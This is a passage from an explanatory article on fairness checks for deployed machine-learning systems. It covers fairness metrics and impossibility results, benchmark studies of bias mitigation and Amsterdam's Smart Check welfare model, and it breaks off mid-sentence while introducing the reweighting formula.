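# Which fairness checks catch systematic disadvantage in deployed AI: bias mitigation in training, subgroup testing, audits and user testing

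## What fairness checks measure and what they are meant to find

Welfare agencies, employers, banks, hospitals and police forces use artificial intelligence to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, extra medical care or a visit from an investigator. Most of these systems are machine-learning models, which are programs that find statistical patterns in past records and apply them to new people, usually by giving each person a score. The organisation then acts on everyone whose score is above a threshold. A model can be accurate on average but wrong far more often for one group of people than for another. Research on algorithmic fairness has produced ways to measure and reduce these differences, and has led to several kinds of check.

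Suppose a city uses a model to choose which housing benefit claims to investigate, and the model flags 40% of the claims from group A and 20% of those from group B. This is a *disparity*, a measured difference between groups, whatever its cause. It is a *systematic disadvantage* if it recurs against group A because of how the model works or is used, rather than by chance in one batch of claims. For example, the model might have learned from years in which investigators concentrated on group A's neighbourhoods. It is an *unjustified disparity* if the purpose of the decision, finding claims that need correcting, does not require it. The best evidence for that would be another model that finds about as many faulty claims with a smaller difference between the groups.

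A disparity may not be systematic, and a systematic disparity may not be unjustified. A small office may flag three claimants from group A in one week by chance. Or group A's claims may contain more errors because its members more often have irregular earnings, which the form handles badly. That disparity is systematic and possibly justified, though the city might do better to fix the form. A single measurement can establish a disparity, and repeated measurement can show that it is systematic, but judging it unjustified requires a view of what the decision is for.

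### Four kinds of check

*Bias mitigation* means changing a system to reduce a chosen disparity. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, sorts the methods by the stage at which they intervene. Pre-processing changes the training data, for instance by reweighting the examples. In-processing changes the training itself by building a fairness condition into the algorithm's objective. Post-processing leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the decision rule applied to its outputs, often by setting a different threshold for each group. The first two require a developer's access, but post-processing needs only the scores and each person's group, so a city could also do it with a purchased system that it cannot inspect or change.

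*Subgroup performance testing* measures a system's error rates separately for each group. The tester needs a set of cases with known group membership and an answer accepted as correct for each case. Anyone who has such a set and can run the system on it can do the test, including the developer, the customer and an outside laboratory.

A *bias audit* examines a system's results for disparities, often while the system is in use. The auditor can be the system's owner, a paid reviewer, or an outsider such as a journalist who obtains the records. With only the decisions and each person's group, an auditor can compare how often each group gets the favourable outcome. To compare error rates, the auditor must also know which decisions were correct, and that information often never becomes available for a live system. For example, nobody learns whether a claim was faulty if it wasn't investigated.

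*Diverse user testing* means having people from different groups use the system and report how it fails them. It needs participants and a working system, but no historical data. A claimant with two surnames might discover that the form drops one of them, so the model treats her payslips as a mismatch. A table of outcomes by ethnicity or sex would not identify the surname field as the cause.

Unlike the other checks, mitigation starts with a particular gap to reduce. A developer who tries to equalise flagging rates between men and women has already chosen the groups and the measure, and succeeds if that gap shrinks. Testing, audits and user trials can also find gaps that nobody had in mind, although a tester who breaks results down only by sex will learn nothing about disability.

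Mitigation, subgroup testing and audits also nearly always require knowing who belongs to which group, and many organisations do not hold that information or may not lawfully use it. The European Union loosened the legal restriction in an amendment to its AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026 according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Providers of high-risk systems may now process sensitive personal data when that is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Under the conditions described in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, synthetic or anonymised data must be inadequate for the job, and the provider must delete the sensitive data after correcting the bias.

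### The measures, on one example

Nearly all the common measures come from a small table called the confusion matrix, which crosses what the system did with what was true.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Needs investigation | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Does not need it | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 claimants each. In A, 400 claims need investigation, and in B, 200 do, so the groups' *base rates* are 40% and 20%. The system finds 80% of these claims in each group, and 80% of its flags are correct in each group. In A, this gives 320 correct flags, 80 wrong flags, 80 missed cases and 520 people correctly left alone. In B, the figures are 160, 40, 40 and 760.

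| Measure | Formula | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate (here, share not flagged) | (TN + FN) / everyone | 60% | 80% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 13.3% | 5% |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | 20% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | 20% | 20% |

The false positive rate and the false discovery rate have the same numerator and are easy to confuse. The false positive rate is the chance that someone with nothing wrong gets flagged, which is what matters to an honest claimant. An investigator opening a file cares about the false discovery rate, the chance that the flag is a mistake. Many papers report the complement of the false discovery rate, the positive predictive value (PPV), which is 80% here.

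*Calibration* applies to scores and not to yes-or-no flags. A score is calibrated between groups if, at every score *s*, the same share of people in each group turn out to need investigation:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, B)$$

where *Y* = 1 means that the claim needs investigation. This asks for more than equal false discovery rates. In the example a flag means the same thing in both groups, but the absence of a flag does not: 80 of A's 600 unflagged claimants have faulty claims, against 40 of B's 800. (Those shares happen to equal the false positive rates, because each group has as many missed cases as wrong flags.)

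The *impact ratio* is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. "Selected" means getting the favourable outcome, which here is not being flagged, so A's ratio is 60/80 = 0.75. This is below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for deciding which hiring procedures deserve scrutiny. In US employment practice, a substantially lower selection rate for one group is called adverse impact. A ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, and a smaller difference can also count if it is statistically and practically significant. Adverse impact does not by itself establish unlawful discrimination. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) points out that the four-fifths rule has since become a general convention in fairness research.

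The official standing of the four-fifths rule is now uncertain. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has approved a final rule rescinding the 1978 guidelines on employee selection, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* reports that the commission voted two to one on 8 December 2026, that the decision covered the four-fifths rule, and that employers remain liable for disparate impact under federal employment law. According to the commission's own summary, quoted in the National Law Review, the plan did not change how other agencies interpret the guidelines.

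The impact ratio can miss large disparities in rare outcomes. Suppose the city flagged only 4% of A and 2% of B. A's members would still be twice as likely to be investigated, but the ratio would be 96/98, or 0.98, and would pass easily.

It is also unreliable in small groups. If the most selected group has a rate of 80% and a subgroup has ten members, six favourable outcomes give a ratio of 0.75 and seven give 0.875, so the result depends on one person's outcome. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) found that standard metrics often flag small intersectional groups, such as older women of one ethnicity, because of what is essentially noise, while fixed cut-offs miss real disparities in large groups. Ferrara proposes a statistical test that adapts to group size and marks the range in which there are too few data to decide.

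### Why the measures cannot all be equal

The system in the example catches the same share of faulty claims in each group, and its flags are equally reliable in both. But an honest claimant in A is more than two and a half times as likely to face an investigation as an honest claimant in B.

The same pattern started a public quarrel in 2016 over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Both statements were true. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with one equation why they had to clash. With *p* for the base rate, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false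 negative rates,

$$\mathrm{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{PPV}}{\mathrm{PPV}}\cdot(1-\mathrm{FNR})$$

The false positive rate is (0.4/0.6) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 13.3% for group A and (0.2/0.8) × (0.2/0.8) × 0.8 = 5% for group B. In both groups, one flag is wrong for every four that are correct. Group A has twice as many correct flags as B, so it also has twice as many wrong ones, and these are spread over 600 honest claimants, compared with 800 in B. If the last two factors are equal across groups and the base rates differ, the false positive rates must differ. In the COMPAS data, from Broward County in Florida, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

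The city cannot equalize false positive rates, false negative rates and the reliability of flags all at once, and Chouldechova lists the options. The city could accept unequal false positive rates, as in the example. It could instead lower A's false positive rate to 5% and keep flags 80% reliable, but then it could make only 150 flags in A, 120 of them right, and would find 30% of A's faulty claims against 80% of B's. (For COMPAS, Chouldechova calculated that the equivalent step would miss about 70% of the Black defendants who went on to reoffend.) Or it could let the reliability of flags differ. With a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20% in both groups, 84% of the flags in A would be right and 67% of those in B. Chouldechova thought this last option might be preferable, at least in some cases.

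In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that a scoring method can meet three fairness conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The first condition is a strict form of calibration, in which 30% of the people given a score of 30% are positive cases in each group. The second is that the average score for positive cases is the same in both groups, and the third is that the average score for negative cases is too. The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to human caseworkers as well as algorithms.

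Equal selection rates are even harder to combine with the other criteria. A system that made no errors would flag 400 people in A and 200 in B, and its impact ratio would still be 0.75. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) states the general result that, when base rates differ, no useful but imperfect score can satisfy more than one of equal score distributions, equal error rates and equal meaning of scores. It also traces the problem to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers on educational and employment tests found that their definitions of fairness conflicted.

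### What the theorem leaves open

It is tempting to conclude that fairness is a fixed budget, so that narrowing one gap must widen another. That does not follow. Suppose the city improves its model until it finds 90% of the faulty claims in each group and 90% of its flags are right. The false positive rates drop to 6.7% and 2.5%. The gap between them has halved, the other two measures are still equal, and fewer honest people in both groups get a visit. (The impact ratio does not move, since the city still flags 400 and 200.)

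The theorem also concerns exact equality, which few organisations need. Raising the original system's threshold slightly for group A could leave 300 right flags and 53 wrong ones in that group. A's false positive rate would then be 8.8% against B's 5%, its false negative rate would be 25% against 20%, and 85% of its flags would be right against 80%. Every gap would be within five percentage points, and the impact ratio would rise to 0.81. However, the system would miss 20 more faulty claims in A, and each group would have a different threshold, which some people will regard as unfair in itself. Whether a real model allows this trade-off depends on how well it ranks people near the threshold.

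Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, studied this room for manoeuvre in general. For the false positive rate, the false negative rate and overall accuracy they derived a formula. If the base rates differ by *ε* and each measure may differ by up to *γ*, the share of all conceivable pairs of error rates that stays open is

$$\frac{4\gamma}{\varepsilon}-\frac{4\gamma^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

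When base rates are 20 points apart, as in the example, a five-point tolerance leaves 75% of the space open and a one-point tolerance leaves 19%. That space includes many useless models, so these percentages are upper limits on the room for useful ones. There is no such simple formula when the reliability of flags replaces accuracy, but a computer search found many workable combinations at a five-point tolerance when base rates differed by less than 20 points.

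They then looked at five real datasets and usually found a selection of people that met the relaxed conditions. The exceptions included two Ukrainian school exams. In the German exam, the outcome rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones. In the Ukrainian-language exam, the rates for girls and boys differed by only six percentage points, but the outcome was rare in both groups. Even where the search succeeded, the program chose people with their true outcomes in view, so the result doesn't show that a model could be trained to find a suitable selection. The conditions are harder to meet for intersectional groups, because their base rates usually lie further apart.

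Kleinberg and colleagues had already proved that even approximately meeting all their conditions requires data close to one of the two exceptional cases. Bell's results are compatible with this because how close the data must be depends on the tolerance, and with a tolerance of five points they can often be well away from either case.

### Why a gap does not settle the matter, and neither does its absence

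In a second version of the example, the score is perfectly calibrated. Every claimant has either a 60% or a 10% chance of a faulty claim, and the score gives the correct figure for each person, using everything known about them. The higher-risk category contains 600 people in A and 200 in B, so the base rates are still 40% and 20%. The city investigates everyone at 60%. On average, it flags 240 of A's 600 honest claimants and 80 of B's 800, which gives false positive rates of 40% and 10%. The rate is four times as high in A even though the city treated people with the same risk identically.

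In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue against requiring equal error rates. When risk is distributed differently in two groups, they argue, accurate scores and a single threshold will ordinarily produce unequal error rates, and equalizing them means treating some low-risk people as high-risk or the reverse. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) also argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness, and observes that base rates in criminal justice differ far more between men and women than between any racial groups. US disparate-impact law similarly prohibits only unjustified disparities, as Corbett-Davies and Goel explain.

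The argument is strong only if the scores reflect true individual risk and the recorded outcomes are correct. Corbett-Davies and Goel themselves give a counterexample. A bank that wants to avoid minority customers could score applicants by neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. If minority and majority applicants default at similar rates within each neighbourhood, the score is calibrated even though the bank turns away creditworthy people because of where they live. The city could do the same with postcodes, out of malice or because it did not bother to collect better information. And if the label, the outcome that the model learned to predict, is wrong more often for one group, that error affects every measure in this section.

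No statistical test can tell an innocent gap between groups from an unfair one using only outcomes, groups and scores. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) constructs two situations in which these three have exactly the same joint distribution. In one, the most accurate score adjusts people up or down for their group membership, or for a stand-in such as the language they speak at home, which looks like profiling. In the other, the most accurate score uses only income, which directly affects whether people repay a loan and happens to differ between groups. Any test restricted to outcomes, groups and scores must give the same result for both situations. Telling them apart requires knowing what went into the score and why it predicts the outcome.

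A check that finds no disparity is no more conclusive. Ferrara notes that a model may favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another. These effects can cancel, so that selection rates match even though individuals face different rules because of their group. Equal numbers can also come from levelling down. For example, the city could match A's false positive rate by wrongly flagging more people in B, which helps nobody in A. The data used in the comparison may also be flawed. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* cites an experiment by Sariola and colleagues in which rebalanced hiring data appeared to reach parity on the usual measures, but a check against data from an audit study showed a remaining disparity of about 10%.

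Adding more measures helps only up to a point. Smola and Smola treat each fairness criterion as a comparison of some average between two groups, and prove that if the groups' data differ at all, some comparison will be unequal no matter how many others are equal. Their definition of a violation is broad enough to include differences that no reasonable person would call unfair, such as a difference in average commuting distance. Still, a system that passes every test on a list may still disadvantage group A in a way that none of those tests measures.

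## Laboratory comparisons of bias mitigation methods

Most of the evidence on bias mitigation comes from experiments on public datasets. Researchers train a model on a table of census or court records to predict one column, such as whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and apply a mitigation method before, during or after training. They then measure accuracy and the gaps between groups on records not used in training. Because no real decision depends on the outcome, a laboratory can run twenty methods on the same people, which an agency with live cases rarely could.

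### Changing the training objective

An ordinary model learns by minimizing a loss, written L(h; D), which measures how badly the model *h* predicts the outcomes in the training data *D*. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene*, give the two usual forms of in-processing. The first adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\min_h \; \mathcal{L}(h;D) + \lambda\,\Omega(h)$$

Here Ω(h) measures unfairness, for instance the difference between two groups' flagging rates, and λ sets its weight relative to the loss. Suppose one candidate model has a loss of 0.30 and a gap of 0.20, and another has a loss of 0.32 and a gap of 0.05. With λ = 0.1 the totals are 0.320 and 0.325, so training selects the first model. With λ = 0.5 they are 0.400 and 0.345, so it selects the second.

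The other form sets a limit on the gap, Δ(h), instead of a price:

$$\min_h \; \mathcal{L}(h;D) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Delta(h) \le \tau$$

The developer chooses the tolerance τ directly. One common algorithm, exponentiated gradient reduction, solves the training problem as a game between two players. The first searches for the model with the lowest sum of loss and penalty, and the second raises the penalty when the gap exceeds τ.

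Adversarial debiasing replaces the fixed formula for unfairness with a second model, the adversary. The main model produces a prediction, and the adversary tries to guess the person's group from that prediction alone. Both then adjust: the adversary to guess better, and the main model to predict the outcome well while making the adversary's job harder. In symbols,

$$\min_h \max_a \; \mathcal{L}(h;D) - \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}}(a,h)$$

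where the last term is the adversary's loss. If even a good adversary can do no better than chance, the predictions carry no information about group membership. That pushes the model towards equal selection rates, whether or not the groups' base rates are equal.

### Setting a threshold for each group

The best-known form of post-processing, a separate threshold for each group, comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Suppose the city from the previous section, with 400 faulty claims and 600 honest ones in group A and 200 and 800 in group B, gets these results at three thresholds:

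| Threshold | A: faulty claims flagged | A: honest claims flagged | B: faulty claims flagged | B: honest claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 340 | 120 (20%) | 170 | 56 (7%) |
| 60 | 320 | 80 (13.3%) | 160 | 40 (5%) |
| 70 | 270 | 42 (7%) | 130 | 20 (2.5%) |

A single threshold of 60 reproduces the city's original system. If the city uses 70 for A and 50 for B, the false positive rate is 7% in both groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro call this *equal opportunity*, meaning that people who deserve the favourable outcome, in this case not being visited, have the same chance of it in each group. The city now finds 440 faulty claims instead of 480. It visits 38 fewer honest people in A and 16 more in B. A claim that scores 65 leads to a visit if the claimant belongs to B, but not if she belongs to A.

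The stricter criterion, *equalized odds*, also requires the city to catch the same share of faulty claims in each group. At the new thresholds it catches 67.5% in A and 85% in B. Two thresholds can match both rates at once only if the groups' trade-off curves cross, so the general method needs some randomness. For example, the city could investigate everyone in B who scores above 70, plus one in twenty of the rest, chosen at random. B's rates would then be about 7% and 67%, nearly the same as A's. But the city would miss 36 faulty claims in B that it could have found, and nobody in A would be better off. Equalized odds limits every group to the accuracy the model achieves for the group it predicts worst. Its inventors present this as an incentive, because poor predictions harm the organisation, which can reduce that harm by collecting better data.

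To choose the thresholds, the city needs a sample of claims whose correct outcomes it knows. Hardt and colleagues also proved that if the scores are close to the best possible predictions from the available data, adjusting them afterwards works nearly as well as any method can under these criteria. A more elaborate method can therefore help much only if the original scores are well short of the best possible.

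### Which stage wins

Many researchers nonetheless assumed that separate thresholds were a crude baseline, and hundreds of papers claimed to improve on them. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) argued that most of those comparisons were unsound. (Hardt co-invented the threshold method.) The papers had often compared methods built on different underlying models, or compared a threshold method that equalized error rates exactly with methods that equalized them only approximately.

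Cruz and Hardt's remedy is "unprocessing", which means resetting a fairness-trained model's group thresholds to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. Suppose a fairness-trained model is 80% accurate with a gap of 2 points, and an ordinary model is 82% accurate with a gap of 15, so neither is clearly better. If the fairness-trained model reaches only 81% after unprocessing, its underlying scores are probably worse than the ordinary model's, and it makes more sense to adjust the ordinary model's thresholds until its gap is 2 points.

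"Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness" compares about 11,000 models trained on six datasets, combining four standard model types with five pre-processing and in-processing methods. In every case, adjusting the most accurate model's thresholds for each group gave a trade-off between accuracy and fairness that matched or beat every alternative, within the margin of error. But in-processing sometimes helped produce that model. On three of the five census tasks, the most accurate model after unprocessing (resetting the thresholds to maximize accuracy) had been trained with an in-processing method.

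Theorists had already built artificial cases in which post-processing does worse than in-processing. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) compares these with Cruz and Hardt's results and concludes that models trained in practice seem to be good enough for post-processing. That fits the theorem, but only for tabular data (rows and columns), on which standard methods already predict about as well as any known method. Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, not images or text.

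Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested post-processing under harder conditions, training models on *differentially private* synthetic data and evaluating them on real people's records. Such data consists of artificial records that imitate a real dataset, with enough random noise added that no single person's record has much influence on them. The benchmark covered eight mitigation methods from all three stages, four datasets, three types of model and 20 random seeds. Post-processing came closer to the ideal of perfect prediction and no gap between groups than pre-processing did in 73% of paired comparisons, and closer than in-processing did in 79%. The average margins were small, at 0.02 and 0.03 on a scale where zero is ideal. The researchers tuned post-processing on real records, while the other methods used only synthetic ones, but the ranking held when they removed this advantage.

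In the same experiment, the effect of mitigation depended on the measure. Compared with no mitigation, the methods on average reduced the gap in true positive rates (the share of positive cases that a model correctly identifies) by 12 percentage points and the gap in selection rates by 9, but increased the gap in overall accuracy by 2.

Individual methods can move two measures in opposite directions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet*, report results for Adult, a set of US census records in which the favourable outcome is a prediction of high income. These are some of their figures for men and women, averaged over four types of model:

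| Method | Accuracy | Gap in selection rates | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 84.9% | 18.1 points | 9.6 points |
| Adversarial debiasing | 84.1% | 4.8 points | 21.8 points |
| Equalized odds post-processing | 82.6% | 10.5 points | 3.7 points |
| Reject option (reverses decisions near the threshold) | 77.6% | 3.6 points | 15.7 points |

Adversarial debiasing nearly closed the gap in selection rates but more than doubled the gap in true positive rates. Theory predicts roughly this result, since more men than women in these records have high incomes. A developer could therefore present the method as a success or as harmful by reporting only one of the two measures. Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, found that the results of pre-processing also depended on the fairness measure. They used an evolutionary search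 to choose how much weight each kind of training record should get, and on eleven datasets the search helped most when its target was equal selection rates.

Even when the fairness measure is fixed, which method ranks first may depend on the training settings. An earlier benchmark ranked an in-processing method called HSIC first, using a single training configuration throughout. In *Different Horses for Different Courses*, Ganesh, Gohar and colleagues (2025) reran the benchmark's seven in-processing methods under many configurations and found that most perform comparably once tuned. HSIC estimates dependence by comparing pairs of records within each training batch, so it did worse on small datasets with small batches. With large batches and a high learning rate, most of the methods that had looked good failed to train properly, and two that had looked mediocre gave good fairness scores. Ganesh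 and colleagues therefore suggest choosing between methods on other grounds, such as running time.

Li and colleagues compared eight conventional mitigation methods with eight that turn each record into a sentence and ask a language model for a prediction, after showing it 16 carefully chosen examples. Across six tasks, the conventional methods had selection gaps 48% smaller on average and accuracy 11% higher. Most of the runs used GPT-4o-mini, but four stronger models, including GPT-5, also did worse than the conventional methods on the Adult data. A language model trained on the full dataset was not significantly fairer than the conventional methods. None of these models is current, so this is weak evidence about today's systems, but it does show that a developer with a table of records loses little by starting with the older, cheaper methods.

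Practice has not followed the benchmarks. *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software* (Das, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) examined 204 public software projects that use fairness libraries and found that in-processing was the most common approach. It also found that users of the libraries struggled to work out what fairness meant in their own case and how to check the result.

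### Who gains and who loses

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Software Fairness Dilemma*, examined which group's results change when a method narrows the gap between groups. They tested eight methods on 44 tasks built from five tabular datasets. In the 32 tasks with a single protected attribute, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64% of the combinations of method and task, and the advantaged group's fell significantly in 52%. Reweighting the training data, for example, lowered the advantaged group's average selection rate from 48.9% to 44.6% and raised the disadvantaged group's from 34.8% to 38.5%.

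Chen and colleagues call this a zero-sum pattern, which slightly overstates it, because their best method, MirrorFair, raised the overall selection rate by about two percentage points. The pattern still differs from earlier findings on images and text, where mitigation often made results worse for every group. One possible reason is that large image models fit their training data almost perfectly and meet the fairness condition there, but fail to meet it on new images. The tabular models made errors on about 9% of their training records and behaved similarly on new ones.

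They also tried applying MirrorFair only to the disadvantaged group and leaving everyone else's predictions unchanged. The disadvantaged group kept its gains, and the advantaged group no longer lost. But the selection gap was significantly larger than with ordinary MirrorFair in half of the 32 tasks, and the overall selection rate rose by another percentage point. A lender might accept the higher selection rate, but a scholarship fund with a fixed number of places could not, because every extra award to one applicant must come from another.

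Group averages also don't measure how arbitrary individual decisions are. Ganesh and colleagues compared models of similar accuracy on the Adult data and measured the share of people whose prediction depended on which model the developer picked. This share was 17% without mitigation and between 28% and 47% with it, depending on the method.

### How far the benchmarks resemble real systems

The studies by Ganesh, Chen, Angelozzi and Li all use both Adult and COMPAS, the court records behind the 2016 dispute, so their agreement is weaker evidence than four independent results would be. Cruz and Hardt refused to use COMPAS, citing measurement errors and variables that give away the outcome. They also rejected German Credit, another popular dataset, which covers 1,000 people from 1973 to 1975 and is encoded in a way that makes it impossible to recover each person's sex accurately. Chen and colleagues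 nevertheless include tasks that measure bias between men and women in German Credit. Adult's task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000, which no organisation has to decide, so a "favourable outcome" on it is only a stand-in for a loan or a job.

Benchmark datasets also label each person's group, usually as one of two categories. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* notes that many post-processing algorithms assume the system has this label when it makes a decision. Using only two categories can also understate a problem. In Cruz and Hardt's income task, the most accurate model had an error-rate gap of 16 points when they compared only white and Black people, while the largest gap was 38 points when they compared four racial groups.

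A deeper problem is that experiments on real datasets treat the recorded outcomes as correct. If the city's past investigators seldom looked closely at group B, some of the "honest" claimants in the threshold table had faulty claims that nobody found. The two 7% rates would then be equal in the records but not in reality. A better mitigation method would not help, because it would rely on the same faulty records.

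### When the population changes

Most benchmarks train and test models on separate parts of one dataset, but a deployed system is often used on people from another place or a later year. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of this change in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 models to read chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training and five alternatives meant to improve fairness or robustness. They mainly measured how much the rate of missed disease differed between groups.

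Within the Boston data, ordinary models that looked for an enlarged heart had a gap of 20 percentage points in the share of cases missed between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Some models trained with bias mitigation closed this gap with similar overall performance. But among models that recognized healthy X-rays, those with smaller error gaps tended to have larger calibration gaps, as the impossibility results would suggest.

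Yang and colleagues then ran the models on X-rays from other sites in the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Models that performed well overall in Boston generally did so elsewhere, but fairness in Boston predicted fairness elsewhere much less reliably. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient characteristic, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more the relationship was only weakly positive. A hospital that bought the model that was fairest on the developer's own test data could therefore have ended up with one of the less fair models for its patients.

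Their explanation is that an X-ray model can infer a patient's age, sex and race from the image, and may use them as shortcuts for detecting disease that work only at the original hospital. Models whose internal representations contained less of this information were often fairer at new sites. A buyer could look for such models, though this would not guarantee fairness. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, used an image generator to add artificial examples of underrepresented groups and conditions to the training data. They report that this made models fairer on data unlike their training set.

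Li and colleagues (2026) also ran a simpler test of a changed population. Earlier papers had reported good fairness for language models on test sets with equal numbers from each group and outcome. When Li and colleagues instead drew 512 people at random from the Adult data, the average selection gap was 138% larger than in a balanced set of the same size, and the gap in true positive rates was 50% larger. A larger selection gap is expected, because balancing removes the difference in base rates. The increase in the true positive rate gap is probably at least partly noise. Balancing should not change the expected true positive rates, but a random sample of 512 contains few high-earning women, and small samples tend to exaggerate gaps. Fairness figures from a balanced test set are therefore a poor guide to what a user of the system would measure.

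Few developers publish tests that would show whether their own systems work equally well for different groups. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, says that validation at several outside sites is still uncommon. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, a review of models that combine several kinds of medical data, says that most studies report only overall performance, without results by group.

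## Amsterdam's welfare model: reweighting the training data

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to screen welfare applications. The city measured the model's bias, reweighted the training data to reduce it, tried the new version on real applicants in 2023, and disclosed the results. When journalists requested the records, the city gave them several versions of the model and ran the journalists' tests on its own data.

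### The city's case and the welfare recipients' objections

In Amsterdam a caseworker checks each welfare application for irregularities and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to a city policy adviser quoted in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted a model to take over the first screening so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. Officials also wanted to remove bias from the process.

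Amsterdam officials knew how much harm such a model could do. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, of childcare benefit fraud after using an algorithm to build risk profiles. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Amsterdam consulted its data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all of them approved. The Participation Council did not. This was a committee of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other citizens that advised the city on welfare. City staff presented the plan to it in late 2021, and in March 2022 the Council called for an end to the experiment. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, records three objections:

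- Treating characteristics such as year of birth as risk factors for fraud is discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data to catch a few irregularities is disproportionate. (The Council put fraud at about 3% of applications.)
- The city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control.

In response, the city dropped age and some other variables but continued with the project. The project manager doubted that the Council would ever have agreed. He may have been right, because the second and third objections would apply even to a model with no gap between groups.

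### The model and the data behind it

The final version scored each application on 15 features, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcode. They used an explainable boosting machine, a type of model that learns a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up, so staff can see what raised a score. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an employee, who decided whether they needed investigating.

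The training data consisted of 3,400 past investigations. Investigators had labelled over half of these cases "investigation-worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients in practice, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The model therefore learned mostly from people somebody already suspected. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

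### One model judged by four measures

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published these figures for the original model:

| Measure | Formula | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | (TP + FP) / everyone | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | FP / everyone | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | 39.60% | 33.33% |

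The model disadvantages non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures but Dutch applicants on the fourth, because flags against Dutch applicants are more often wrong. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in the data and 60% of the non-Dutch ones counted as worth investigating. With base rates that far apart, the measures can easily give conflicting results.

The city chose to equalise the *false positive share*, the number of wrong flags divided by the size of the whole group. Investigating people without cause harms them, and the city wanted to spread that burden evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because that measure concerns the efficiency of the model's predictions more than their impact on vulnerable groups.

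The false positive share is also easier to calculate, because a city only needs to re-examine the applications that the model flagged. The false positive rate also requires knowing how many of the unflagged applications were in order.

However, equal false positive shares don't give honest applicants equal treatment. Suppose the city had brought both shares in the table to 15%. Honest applicants make up 40% of the non-Dutch group and 53% of the Dutch group, so the same share of wrong flags would fall on a smaller part of the non-Dutch group. An honest non-Dutch applicant would have a 37% chance of being wrongly flagged, compared with 28% for an honest Dutch applicant.

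### How reweighting works

The city first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, and men 14% more often than women. The city also measured bias among its caseworkers, who wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. The model's bias was larger overall.

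To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Reweighting is a pre-processing method that makes some records count more than others when the model learns. The standard formula, from the computer scientists Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders, gives a record from group *g* with outcome *y* the weight

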